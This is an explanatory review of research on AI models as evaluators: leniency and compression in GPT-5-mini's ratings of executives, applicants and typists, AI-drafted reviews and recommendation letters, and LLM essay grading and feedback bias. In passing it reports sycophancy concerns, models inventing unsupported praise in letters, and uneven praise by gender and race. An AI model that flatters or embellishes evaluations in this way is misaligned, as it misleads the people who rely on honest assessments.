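In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested how generously GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates people in three settings, each with a firmer standard of good performance than the last. They told the model to answer only with a number.

The researchers tried two versions of a five-point scale. On the labelled scale, 5 meant "Outstanding / Exceptional", 3 meant "Meets Expectations" and 1 meant "Unsatisfactory". On the other, each number stood for a fifth of the group, from the worst 20% (1) to the best 20% (5). They also varied whether the model rated people one at a time or in groups of three or five.

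The researchers first asked the model to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The request gave only the executive's name, the company and the year, 2024, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. On the labelled scale, it gave about 60% of the executives a 3 and almost never used the bottom two ratings. The average was 3.41. Studies have found much the same pattern in firms' ratings of their own staff.

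These ratings do not prove inflation, because nobody knows how many of the executives really exceeded expectations. OPM's complaint about federal ratings has the same weakness. The scale of fifths avoids this problem because exactly a fifth of the executives belong in each class, however good or bad they are, so the correct average is 3. The model's average was 3.57. It put 3.4% of the executives in the second-lowest class and 0.2% in the lowest. In a group of about 500, 0.2% is one person, and the lowest class should have had 100.

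The model's lack of information about the executives can't fully explain this. A rater who knows little about the people being rated should give mostly middle ratings and use the top and bottom classes equally rarely. GPT-5-mini put far more executives in the top two classes than in the bottom two, so its ratings were too high as well as compressed.

Rating the executives in groups reduced compression but not inflation, because the ratings spread out mostly at the top. When the model rated five executives at a time, the average on the scale of fifths rose by another 0.1, and the model still put only 0.8% of the executives, about four people, in the lowest class.

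Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model's evaluations are generous because of its training text, since public writing about business leaders is seldom harsh. This is plausible, but they did not test it. GPT-5-mini had also been trained further to work as a chat model, which could have contributed. Sycophancy is a less likely cause, since the requests contained no opinion of any executive.

### Rating applications of known quality

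An executive's reputation can be wrong. For a clearer benchmark, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write short job applications for three entry-level posts (business analyst, engineering trainee and software developer). They drew a quality level from 1 to 5 at random for each application and told the model to write one that would fall in that fifth of the applicant pool. A separate copy of the model then rated the applications without seeing the assigned levels.

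When the AI rated applications one at a time on the labelled scale, it overrated the weak ones and gave the strong ones roughly the ratings they deserved. Most applications written to be a 1 received a 2 or a 3, and most written to be a 2 received a 3 or a 4. Raising only the weak applications' ratings inflates the average and narrows the spread. Across all group sizes, an application one level better received a rating only about 0.73 points higher.

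Here, rating applications in groups of five made the model less generous. The average rating fell by 0.27 on the labelled scale and by 0.49 on the scale of fifths, where the model now put roughly 20% of applications in each class, as instructed. The ratings also became more accurate. On the labelled scale, the average distance between an application's rating and its assigned level fell from 0.75 to about 0.51.

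Using the scale of fifths by itself spread the ratings out, but they were hardly any closer to the assigned levels than ratings on the labelled scale. An employer that imposes a target distribution could therefore get ratings that look properly spread and still put many people in the wrong class.

Rating people in groups raised the executives' ratings and lowered the applicants'. Rilke and Sliwka propose that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger. The executives' ratings had bunched in the middle, so comparison spread them out, mostly upwards, while the applicants' ratings had bunched near the top and had more room to fall. A simpler possibility is that the model could compare the contents of five applications and identify a weaker one, whereas for the executives it had only five names and no new facts. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

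Using the same model to write and rate the applications is a weakness. If GPT-5-mini made the really bad applications better than intended, a 2 or a 3 might be a fair rating for them. The published examples are somewhat reassuring, at least for the extremes. The bottom-fifth applicant for the analyst job has "used Excel a bit" and rambles through a single long sentence, while the top-fifth applicant graduated in the top 10% and has built data pipelines. The quality of the writing also can't easily explain why ratings fell when the model saw the same applications in groups.

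### Rating measured output, with a bonus at stake

In the last setting, evaluations could be checked against workers' actual scores. Sliwka and a colleague had earlier paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to type out the text in 100 hard-to-read images over ten pages. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each supervisor saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page, the average for all workers (42.5% correct), and how widely workers' scores varied. The supervisor then estimated the worker's score on all ten pages, from 0 to 100.

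One page is weak evidence, because its time limit could have been short or long and the worker could have been lucky. Suppose a worker got 3 of the 10 images right, or 30%, when the average is 42.5%. The best estimate is only about half that far below average, at roughly 36%. Golman and Bhatia's ideal manager made the same kind of adjustment for Barry and Bob.

Some supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's pay, which was $1 plus up to $2 in proportion to the rating. The others believed that it had no consequences. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same instructions and information, with and without the passage about pay.

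| Who rated a worker with 3 of 10 correct | No bonus | Bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Average human supervisor | about 35 | about 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | about 36 | about 36 |

These figures come from linear fits to the ratings. When a bonus was at stake, the human supervisors added 9.7 points on average, which gave a stranger online about 19 cents more, while the model added none. The supervisors behaved much like the managers at OPM, whose ratings also decided bonuses.

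Without a bonus, the average of the human ratings was about as accurate as the model's ratings, but individual human ratings were less accurate. Supervisors who had seen the same result gave ratings that were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, while the model's ratings stayed close to the statistical optimum. Replacing a human with the model reduced the average error by about 9 points when there was no bonus and by nearly 13 when there was one. Most of the model's advantage therefore came from its consistency, and only the additional few points came from its ratings not being influenced by the worker's pay.

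That indifference may not help much if a manager still has the last word. When managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings, their leniency returned, according to BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*

### Vague standards and known distributions

The researchers also had the model rate the typists from 1 to 5, using the same two scales as before. On the labelled scale it was only slightly lenient, but it gave 56.5% of the workers a 3. It could judge how each worker compared with the rest, but not how good a worker had to be to exceed expectations. On the scale of fifths, the leniency and the excess of 3s disappeared, even though the model rated workers one at a time.

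| What the model had to go on | Labelled scale | Scale of fifths |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's name and company | About 60% in the middle, hardly anyone at the bottom | One executive at the bottom instead of 100 |
| The text of an application | Weak applications one or two grades too high | Close to the right spread when rating five at a time |
| One page of output, plus the average and spread for all workers | 56.5% in the middle, little leniency | Neither bias |

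GPT-5-mini was generous when it judged from a general impression, and accurate when it had a measurement and everyone else's results for comparison. A precise scale was not enough by itself, since the model had one for the executives and did not use the bottom of it. Good data was not enough either, since the typists' ratings still bunched in the middle until each number had a definite meaning.

This explanation is not certain, because the three settings differ in other ways. The executives are famous while the typists are anonymous, and the model read prose about the applicants but a number about the typists. A cleaner experiment would keep the typists and leave out the average and the spread, to see whether leniency returned.

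Most office workers' performance is harder to measure than a typist's but easier to measure than an executive's. A sales manager has figures for every member of the team, and a support manager can count resolved complaints. Someone who supervises lawyers or designers has mostly impressions, and a model drafting reviews from those impressions would probably be lenient.

These results only partly support the worry that models are more generous than a careful human. In the typing experiment, where the answer a careful person would give can be calculated, the model was not too generous. It was too generous to executives and weak applicants, but no human rated the same people, so the results don't show whether a manager would have been stricter. Many would not have been, given how managers usually rate their staff.

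### Other models can be harsh

These findings come from one small model, and others behave differently. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared ratings from 33 combinations of model and method with human workers' ratings of the same responses to work tasks, on a nine-point scale. In 29 of the 33, the AI's scores were lower on average than the workers', and the median gap was 1.18 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest. Its scores averaged 3.23 points below the workers', and it rated 86% of the responses lower than they did.

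These were judgements of a piece of work, not of a person's performance over a year, and models may criticize a document more readily than a named person. Even so, an employer can't assume that an AI rater will be lenient. Ratings might be lenient or harsh depending on which model the employer bought, and an employee's rating could change because their department switched models, even if their work stayed the same.

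The same comparison shows that compressed scores can do harm even when their average is nearly right. On average, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave scores only 0.12 points higher than the workers did. But its scores bunched together near the pass mark, and it passed 78.4% of the responses, compared with the workers' 61.1%. A company that checked only the average would have judged this model the fairest of the 33. If the company used it to decide who was "fully successful", it might pass a lot of people their colleagues would have failed.

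### The text of the review

No model wrote a review in these experiments. GPT-5-mini could rate an executive 3 and still write a review that sounded like a 5, as peer reviewers do when they reject a paper in complimentary language. The leniency in the ratings may therefore understate the leniency in AI-drafted reviews, or the two may have little to do with each other.

Few studies have examined the text of AI-drafted reviews. No published study seems to compare them with what the same managers would have written unaided, or with an independent record of the employee's work. An article in Carrier Management warns that AI-assisted reviews may be too positive because chatbots are sycophantic. This is a reasonable inference from research on other tasks, but not a finding about reviews.

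Most studies that do look at the text are about bias between groups. Textio, which sells software for writing feedback, had ChatGPT write performance feedback and looked for gendered language. *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* reports the same patterns the company found in real feedback to more than 25,000 people, where men were more often called "confident" and women more often "helpful". This is some evidence that a model imitates the reviews people write, which were already inflated.

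Kieran Snyder, a co-founder of Textio, later asked ChatGPT for feedback on a digital marketer who had had a tough first year, according to GeekWire. In some requests the marketer had gone to Harvard, and in others to Howard, a historically Black university. Snyder was comparing the feedback for the two graduates, but a similar test could measure praise inflation. A researcher could show each draft to readers who hadn't seen the request and ask them how the marketer's year had gone. If many of them thought it had gone well, the draft would be inflated, since every request describes a tough year.

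Other researchers have studied how employees react to AI involvement. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, showed 192 Hungarian employees the same feedback, which praised their punctuality and told them to communicate better, but varied how the manager had supposedly produced it. Employees who believed AI had written all of it reacted worst. Those who believed the manager had written it and used AI to refine the wording reacted about as well as those who believed no AI was involved. Pan, Froese and Xue (2025), in *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, likewise measured satisfaction, in scenario experiments with 1,002 people. Neither study can show whether AI makes the text kinder, and in the Hungarian study everyone read the same words.

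Employees appear to care whose opinion they are reading. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, explains in a Carrier Management article that an employee who learns AI helped write a good review can no longer be sure the boss thinks they did a good job.

### Polished reviews that say little

In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (*Harvard Business Review*, May 2026), Dellarocas worries less that AI will make reviews too kind than that it will make them all sound polished. Managers have never described performance reliably. They remember selectively, have favourites, and differ in how well they tell a story, so two managers can describe identical performance in very different ways. AI drafting doesn't fix this, because the manager still supplies the same patchy observations, but it gives every review the same fluent, confident voice. Dellarocas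 argues that readers are therefore losing the ability to tell a careful evaluation from generic praise by how it is written.

This would be compression of the prose, and it could happen even if AI drafts were no more favourable than human ones. The article doesn't measure it. Readers also may not lose much. If managers describe identical work differently because some of them write better, then part of the variation that AI removes was misleading, and an employee whose manager writes poorly might be glad to see it go. Readers lose useful information only if the quality of the writing used to reflect how closely the manager had paid attention. It probably did to some extent, because an inattentive manager would have struggled to fill a page with specifics.

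Dellarocas proposes that managers use AI to find evidence instead of adjectives. For example, a review would link to a memo in which the employee caught a mistaken assumption, rather than say that the employee "demonstrates strategic leadership". The manager would open the memo and judge it. The AI would search project documents and meeting notes but not private messages. The employee would see the results first and choose what went into the review.

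This should prevent most embellishment, because an invented achievement has no memo to link to, but it would do less to prevent inflation. One of the article's sample prompts asks the AI to find examples where the employee changed the direction of a project or helped someone solve a technical problem, which is another request for successes only. If the employee then picks the best examples, the review could be far too favourable even if every item in it is true. Asking for the projects that went badly would help, but employees would be unlikely to select those if they could choose.

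Like JPMorgan, Dellarocas would never let AI produce the rating. In jobs with measurable output, that rules out the one use of AI in appraisals that has good evidence of improving on human judgement. But Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, points out in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that promotions, bonuses and layoffs all depend on the evaluation, so any bias in it spreads to those decisions. And few jobs can be scored like a typing test. A model given only what the company can count would underrate someone who spends half the week helping colleagues.

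## Recommendation letters

Researchers have tested AI-written recommendation letters more directly than AI-written performance reviews, with several teams showing human and AI letters to experienced readers. Most of this work comes from medicine, where a senior doctor may write dozens of letters a year for students seeking residencies. The studies are small, and the models they tested are years out of date.

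### Polishing notes or starting from the CV

Some referees write down what they think of a student and have a model turn it into prose. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who directs a critical care course at Emory University, used to write letters in bullet points for her husband to tidy up. She now gives the bullet points to Microsoft Copilot and edits the result, according to *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Ronald Rodriguez, a urologist in San Antonio, tells a model whatever comes to mind about a student, gets a draft in about 30 seconds, and asks for several revisions before editing the last one. In one example, he describes the student as kind, compassionate and very intelligent, with insights that many people at that level never would have. A letter made this way will be glowing, but the referee's own notes already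 contain glowing praise.

Other referees start from the applicant's own materials. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* (Leung, 2023) suggests giving a model the applicant's CV and having it write the relevant parts of the letter. Some software makes this very easy. In *AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, MrHonner describes finding a button to compose the letter with AI in Naviance, a website schools use for college applications. MrHonner, a teacher who spends about 100 hours a year on some 30 letters, decided not to use it.

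A letter based on the referee's notes starts with the referee's opinion of the applicant, while one based on a CV or personal statement starts with the applicant's own. Personal statements rarely mention faults such as frequent lateness. Even before AI, though, referees did not always write careful, individual letters. Rodriguez used to open an old letter, change the name and add a few observations, and Leung notes that some referees ask candidates to write the first draft.

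### How many letters involve AI

In spring 2024, the research organization foundry10 surveyed more than 400 teachers. Government Technology reports that 130 used AI to help with recommendation letters and 267 did not. About half of the users wanted to make the task less stressful, and about a third thought AI improved their letters. In EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025), one of the researchers says the share of teachers using AI this way has most likely risen since. Some use is minor. A school counsellor writing for Edutopia, who had 60 to 70 final-year students, used a model only to check grammar and suggest other phrasings.

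There is no comparable figure for university professors. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 American faculty members in the summer of 2025. It found that 77% had used AI in their work, but the survey's list of purposes did not include letters.

The best evidence for medical residencies comes from detection software. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, checked 660 letters for applicants whom the University of Connecticut had interviewed. The software flagged 5.6% of letters in the 2022–23 application cycle, 5.0% in 2023–24 and 17.6% in 2024–25. Referees wrote most of the 2022–23 letters before ChatGPT existed, so those flags were probably false alarms. An earlier test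 of the same software found that it wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, about the rate in the first two cycles. Allowing for false alarms at that rate, about 13% of the 2024–25 letters involved AI.

Even that figure is rough. The same software flagged 65% of the applicants' personal statements in 2022–23, which is implausible because hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT in time that year. It may also miss AI-drafted letters that a referee edited heavily.

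### Seven applicants and 21 letters

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) compared letters for seven medical students invited to interview for West Virginia University's family medicine residency. The researchers took two human-written letters from each student's application and had ChatGPT 3.5 write a third, telling it to act as a physician and giving it the qualifications that the student had highlighted in a personal statement. Eight faculty members rated the quality of all 21 letters from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing that AI had written any of them.

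The researchers used the residency programme's pre-interview scores to divide the seven applicants into a stronger and a weaker group. The published averages imply that the stronger group had four applicants and the weaker group had three.

| Average rating | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human letters | 3.63 | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| AI letters | 4.13 | 4.17 | −0.04 |
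| Difference | +0.50 | +1.32 | |

Across all seven applicants, the AI letters averaged 4.14 and the human letters 3.29. If these ratings reflect how favourable the letters were, the AI letters show level inflation of 0.85 relative to the human letters. A uniform increase of 0.85 would have put the stronger applicants at 4.48 and the weaker ones at 3.70, leaving the gap between the two groups unchanged.

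But the weaker applicants gained far more than the stronger ones, so the gap disappeared. Subtracting 0.85 from the AI letters' actual ratings leaves 3.28 for the stronger group and 3.32 for the weaker group, so a reader can no longer tell which group is better. The top of the scale can't fully explain this compression, because an average of 4.48 would still have fitted below 5.

### What the ratings measured

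The researchers told the raters to judge the letter, not the candidate, and left them to decide what "quality" meant. A high rating could therefore reflect clear prose rather than strong praise. Robert Snedegar told the AAMC that the AI letters "flowed better" and appeared more professional. If the raters noticed only these differences, the study shows that ChatGPT writes more smoothly than busy doctors, not that it praises candidates more.

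Yet the raters scored human letters higher when the applicant was stronger, despite the instruction. They may have found it hard to judge the letter separately from the candidate, or referees may take more trouble over students they admire. Either way, the quality of a letter gave the reader a clue about the applicant only when a human had written it. Dellarocas expected AI to remove the same kind of clue from performance reviews.

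The prompt made it likely that the letters would praise applicants about equally, because it contained only the strengths each applicant had chosen to emphasize. ChatGPT could identify a weaker applicant only if those strengths were unimpressive. A human stranger given the same list might have written equally uniform letters. The AAMC article describes the AI letters as rewritten versions of the human ones, but according to the published method, ChatGPT worked from the personal statements. The difference matters because a rewrite of a lukewarm letter might have stayed lukewarm. The result therefore applies to letters written from an applicant's materials, and may not apply to a referee like Daniels Torrisi who starts with her own notes.

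The sample is also tiny. The weaker group had only six human letters, and two terrible ones could have produced the whole gap. The paper also doesn't list what went into the programme's scores. If they included the letters, applicants with good human letters would have been more likely to land in the stronger group, and some of the gap would come from how the groups were formed. All seven applicants had done well enough to get an interview, so none were really weak.

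Besides inflation, Snedegar and colleagues suggest a more welcome explanation. Some applicants may have had poor letters because they lacked a strong advocate, and AI may have presented their strengths properly for the first time. If so, compression would remove a misleading difference. This could be true of some of the three applicants, but all three were also weaker by the programme's own scores, so at least part of the difference between the human letters was probably deserved.

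### Readers who were not impressed

*Should my recommendation letter be written by artificial intelligence?* (Mansour, Burman and colleagues, 2024) found that readers preferred human letters. Three orthopaedic programme directors compared letters that three members of staff had written for 13 applicants with an AI version of each. One director chose the AI version for four applicants, and the other two chose it for five each, so the directors chose the human letter in 25 of 39 comparisons.

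Prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation, because the director who chose the AI version least often had recognized only two of the 13 AI letters, while the other two recognized 12 and 10. But with so few letters, any one director's preference could easily have been due to chance.

This result doesn't refute the West Virginia study, since a programme director might prefer a more candid human letter to a more flattering AI one. Mansour and colleagues did not report separate results for stronger and weaker applicants, so their study can't show whether AI narrowed the differences between the two groups.

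*Brain versus bot* (Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues, 2023) found that readers could barely tell human and AI letters apart. The letters supported four doctors for promotion to associate professor. Two experienced referees wrote one for each doctor, and so did two junior colleagues using ChatGPT, one with GPT-3.5 and the other with GPT-4. The junior colleagues could change their prompts but could not add to the text. All four writers worked from the same anonymous lists of achievements.

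Thirty-two academic physicians read eight letters each and correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one 59.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Those who had read more than 100 letters in their careers did no better. On a five-point scale of quality, the human letters averaged 2.21 and the AI letters 2.08, a difference that could be due to chance.

The readers gave higher ratings to letters they believed a human had written (2.49, against 1.72 for suspected AI letters). This may reflect prejudice against AI, but they guessed the author after reading each letter, so they may have assumed AI wrote the letters they already disliked.

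Neither kind of letter was persuasive. On a scale where 2 meant that the letter would not affect the doctor's chances of promotion, the human letters averaged 1.61 and the AI letters 1.54. The experienced referees were at an unusual disadvantage because they knew nothing about the doctors beyond the lists. Their letters suggest that a referee's main advantage over a model is having worked with the person, and that a referee who gives the model only a CV loses that advantage.

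### Praise for people the model knows nothing about

In these studies, readers rated how good the letters were, not how much praise they contained. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed the letters' wording. Research assistants requested 1,400 letters from ChatGPT 3.5, one at a time, giving only a name and an occasion, such as a research position or an award for a kind colleague. The model had no facts about these people, so any particular talent or achievement it mentioned was embellishment.

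The researchers planned to compare how positive the letters were, using a program that counts different types of words, but abandoned the comparison because nearly every letter scored at the top of the program's scale. This shows how readily the model praises a stranger, but we can't conclude that it praises more than a human would, because the requests asked for a recommendation without mentioning weaknesses and the researchers did not analyze human letters the same way. They also did not vary the candidates' ability, so the uniform tone isn't evidence that the model compresses differences between candidates.

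*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* examined what models invent when they have some facts about a person. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Alpaca biographies adapted from Wikipedia and collected more than 10,000 usable letters. A separate model checked whether the biography supported each sentence in a letter. The researchers treated unsupported sentences as invented and compared their tone with that of the whole letter.

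For men, the invented sentences were significantly more positive than the letters they came from. The same was almost certainly true for women, although the researchers do not draw attention to it. They were looking for gender bias, so for women they tested only whether the invented sentences were less positive. The p-values were 1.00 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Alpaca, and in a one-sided test, values so close to 1 mean that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. By the same reasoning, the invented sentences contained less about leadership and initiative than the rest of the letter, for both sexes.

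The typical invention was therefore pleasant and unspecific, as when ChatGPT called a comedian "a joy to work with", which suggests padding.

The method wrongly counts opinions as inventions. A biography seldom says that its subject is a joy to work with, so an honest referee's compliment would also fail the check. Leaving the sentence in does no harm if the referee agrees with it. It becomes a problem when the model writes it about everyone and referees sign it for people they found difficult.

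### Different praise for men and women

The researchers also tested directly for gender bias by swapping the names and pronouns in the biographies. Given the same facts, both models wrote more positive letters for men and used more "agentic" language in them, meaning words about leading, speaking up and taking the initiative. In one pair of letters, ChatGPT called the man "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind" and said that the woman took pride in her work and collaborated well. Both descriptions are kind, but *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* cites research in which readers considered agentic candidates more employable.

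With thousands of letters, even a slight difference would be statistically significant, so these results don't show how much an admissions committee would notice. But a model that praises men more makes praise inflation uneven.

Human referees have the same habits. Leung cites an older study of letters for medical faculty in which the nouns "accomplishment" and "achievement" appeared in 13% of letters for men and 3% for women. "Compassionate" and a phrase about relating well to patients and staff appeared in 16% of letters for women and 4% for men. The models probably learned at least some of these habits from human writing.

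The bias also depends on the request. Kaplan and colleagues found that letters for women's names contained more communal or doubt-raising language in four of six versions of the request, but language about achievement favoured men in some versions and women in others. Leaving out the applicant's gender may help. Preiksaitis and colleagues removed it from their lists of achievements, and most of the eight AI letters scored fairly close to neutral on a calculator of gendered words. Some referees already withhold identifying details from the model to protect students' privacy, and they could also withhold names and pronouns to reduce bias.

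Models from 2023 or earlier wrote all of these letters, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), in which six models acted as recruiters and rated candidates out of 10. Women averaged 7.53 when the job advertisement used communal language and 6.72 when it used agentic language, while men's scores were unaffected. Newer models can therefore still judge men and women differently, but a model that gives a woman a lower score might not write her a weaker letter.

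### Comparing the letter with the referee's opinion

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the strength of the praise in an AI-drafted letter with that in the material the referee supplied. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much praise the model adds when a referee starts from notes.

The experiment would not be difficult. Referees would privately rank some real students, as standardized letter forms already require, and then write notes on each. A model would turn the notes into letters, and readers who saw only the letters would guess how the referee had ranked each student. Comparing the guesses with the rankings would show both level inflation and compression. A checker could count the embellishments by comparing each letter with the notes.

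The same referees should also write some letters without AI, because readers may overestimate students from those letters too. For these, referees should be free to work as they normally do, even if that means reusing old letters. Rodriguez told the AAMC that AI makes letters "much more personal", since it is easy to add experiences with a student to the prompt. This is only one user's impression, but it is plausible for someone who used to recycle old letters. Comparing AI drafts only with letters carefully written from scratch could make AI look worse than it is for the many students who would otherwise have got a reused one.

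## Grades and comments on students' work

Researchers can give the same student work to a model and to human markers and compare the results. This is much harder to do with letters or annual reviews. A referee, for example, may be the only person who knows how a student behaved on a hospital ward. Marks and comments need separate comparisons, since even a human teacher may write "great effort" under a C.

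### Lower marks than human markers give

In 2024, two researchers at the testing organization ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, according to The Hechinger Report. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6 with the same scoring guide. The experts' scores averaged 3.7 and the model's averaged 2.8. The experts gave 732 essays the top mark, while GPT-4o gave it to three. In 1,221 cases, about 9%, the model gave a 3 to an essay that the experts had rated a 5. These experts come close to the "careful human" of the first premise, since they knew how to rate writing and presumably had no reason to flatter students they had never met. Seeing scored examples might have made the model less severe, but ETS did not show it any.

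Newer models are often strict too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them gave lower marks on average than the human markers. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from four school assignments, and all 11 were stricter than the human markers on every assignment, typically by 12 to 31% of the scale. The average marks of two trained humans differed by about 1%.

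The largest gaps between models' and humans' marks come from some of the most recent models. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, with gaps ranging from 6 points out of 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. The teaching assistants may have been generous, and the models had no record of whether each student's code ran. But a 48-point gap, which would turn an 80 into a 32, is probably too large for generosity alone to explain.

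Haiku's average mark was the closest to the teaching assistants', but its marks correlated least with theirs (0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points too low, but its marks correlated most (0.74). A teacher could correct much of Opus's severity by adding points to everyone's mark, but no such adjustment would fix Haiku's ranking. Alexander also planted errors in copies of a project that a model had written. Haiku gave full marks to every copy, including one that presented random numbers as downloaded data. The other six models gave that copy zero, but most of them took off only a few points, or none, for a wrong headline result.

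Models do better with a detailed marking scheme. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) gave models a reference solution and a breakdown of the marks for two computing exams. Two people had also marked every script. On the first exam, the best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, had almost no bias, and its marks were closer to the average of the two humans' marks than the humans' marks were to each other. This comparison favours the model a little, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors, but the model also did well in a fairer test against a single marker.

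| Work marked | Models | Model average compared with human average | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,121 American school essays | GPT-4o | 0.9 lower on a scale of 1 to 6 | 3 top marks, against the humans' 732 |
| 977 Brazilian practice essays | 12 models | From 189 lower to 30 higher, out of 1,000 | Correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 |
| 1,400 English school essays | 11 models | 12 to 31% of the scale lower | Best correlation 0.51 to 0.69, against 0.62 to 0.77 between humans |
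| 56 data science projects | 7 models | 6 to 48 lower, out of 100 | Correlation of 0.46 to 0.74 |
| 570 computer vision exams | Gemini 3 Flash | About the same | Typical gap of 1.64 out of 35, against 2.61 between humans |

In some studies, though, AI models graded generously. Habibullah and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 open models they tested gave marks that were too high on the second computing exam, which 1,038 students took. *Beyond Red Pen* reports that ChatGPT graded dermatology students' clinical reasoning slightly more generously than human assessors did. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another comparison in which models gave higher grades than instructors and did not distinguish well between weaker submissions.

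### How much depends on the instructions

A teacher can change how generously a model grades with a sentence or two of instruction. Habibullah and colleagues told models to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that did not run. On the first exam, this raised the errors of 14 of the 17 open models to more than three times the usual gap between two human graders. Two models gave every student about zero. On the second exam, the same instruction made seven models more accurate because it offset their leniency. The leading commercial models shifted less, but a lenient instruction made GPT-5.4 more accurate on the first exam and led it to give about 8 marks out of 65 too many on the second.

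In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) found that six model set-ups marked a discrete mathematics exam too harshly when the instructions required complete justification. Telling them to reward partly correct ideas brought all six closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical error in the total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. That drop could be chance, since there were only about 28 scripts, but it suggests that a more generous instruction can correct the average mark without ranking students more accurately.

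### Weak work raised and strong work lowered

In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4's average grade on master's essays matched the human average, but it gave mostly middle grades. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023), an earlier model rated most answers "good" or "very good", which made the answers hard to tell apart.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters on 5,269 essays. The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than the humans did, and strong essays lower ones. The researchers read the essays with the largest disagreements and found that models gave some credit to short, thin essays for answering the question, and took marks off well-developed essays for spelling and punctuation errors that the human raters had overlooked.

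Part of this pattern could be a statistical illusion. Human marks include some luck, as the typists' scores did, so a second marker would tend to give the lowest-rated essays higher marks even without compressing the range. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting essays by one human's marks and comparing the models with a different human. Compression remained on two of the four English assignments, vanished on the third and reversed on the fourth, a long narrative. Mathew and colleagues took from that collection the same two assignments where compression remained, so their finding is probably real for those essays, but they might not have found it with the other two.

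In the ETS results, GPT-4o's marks were about 1.1 points below the experts' for Asian American students and about 0.9 below for white, Black and Hispanic students, although neither the experts nor the model was told anyone's race. The ETS researchers do not know the cause of this apparent racial bias, but it may also be a result of GPT-4o almost never using the top of the scale. The Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection, so avoiding top marks would lower their marks the most, whatever their race.

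Strict and compressed marks can do a lot of harm when there is a pass mark. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest models Sunkavalli tested, would have wrongly failed 56% of the Brazilian essays, judged by the human marks. Adjusting for the model's average severity, using 100 human-marked essays, cut these wrongful failures to 10% of essays, but another 16% then wrongly passed.

### What the comments praise

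Mathew and colleagues also found that the models' comments generally matched their marks. Essays with low marks received mostly criticism, and those with high marks received mostly praise, though the pattern was weaker for qualities such as word choice. This is some evidence against the idea that models give harsh marks but warm comments. However, the researchers had asked the models to explain each mark, which encouraged comments that matched it, so a teacher who asks only for comments might get kinder ones.

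AI feedback on students' work seems almost guaranteed to include some praise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), every model included general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback. Most student work has something good about it, so this isn't necessarily inflation, but students can't use a compliment that everyone receives to judge whether their work is good.

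AI comments are usually specific to the student's work. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) classed 91% of AI feedback as mostly specific to the essay and another 8% as highly specific, although some students complained that it was generic or repetitive. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students liked human comments for quoting their work and giving page numbers, and AI comments for their clear structure and concrete next steps, though some said the AI comments lacked critical insight. None of these studies measured how much a careful teacher would have praised the same work, so they can't show whether the AI comments were too kind.

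### The same essay from a different student

Comments can also change when the work stays the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models to comment on 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, adding one sentence about the student to some requests. They looked for words that became more or less common in the comments when that sentence was added.

When the request described the student as unmotivated, the comments used words such as "great", "love" and "let's" more often. Compared with comments for white students, comments for Black students included "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "unclear" and "evidence" less often. Tan and colleagues conclude that Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled students received more praise and less constructive criticism than the students they were compared with. The researchers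 cite evidence that white teachers, in particular, also overpraise minority students and withhold criticism for fear of seeming racist.

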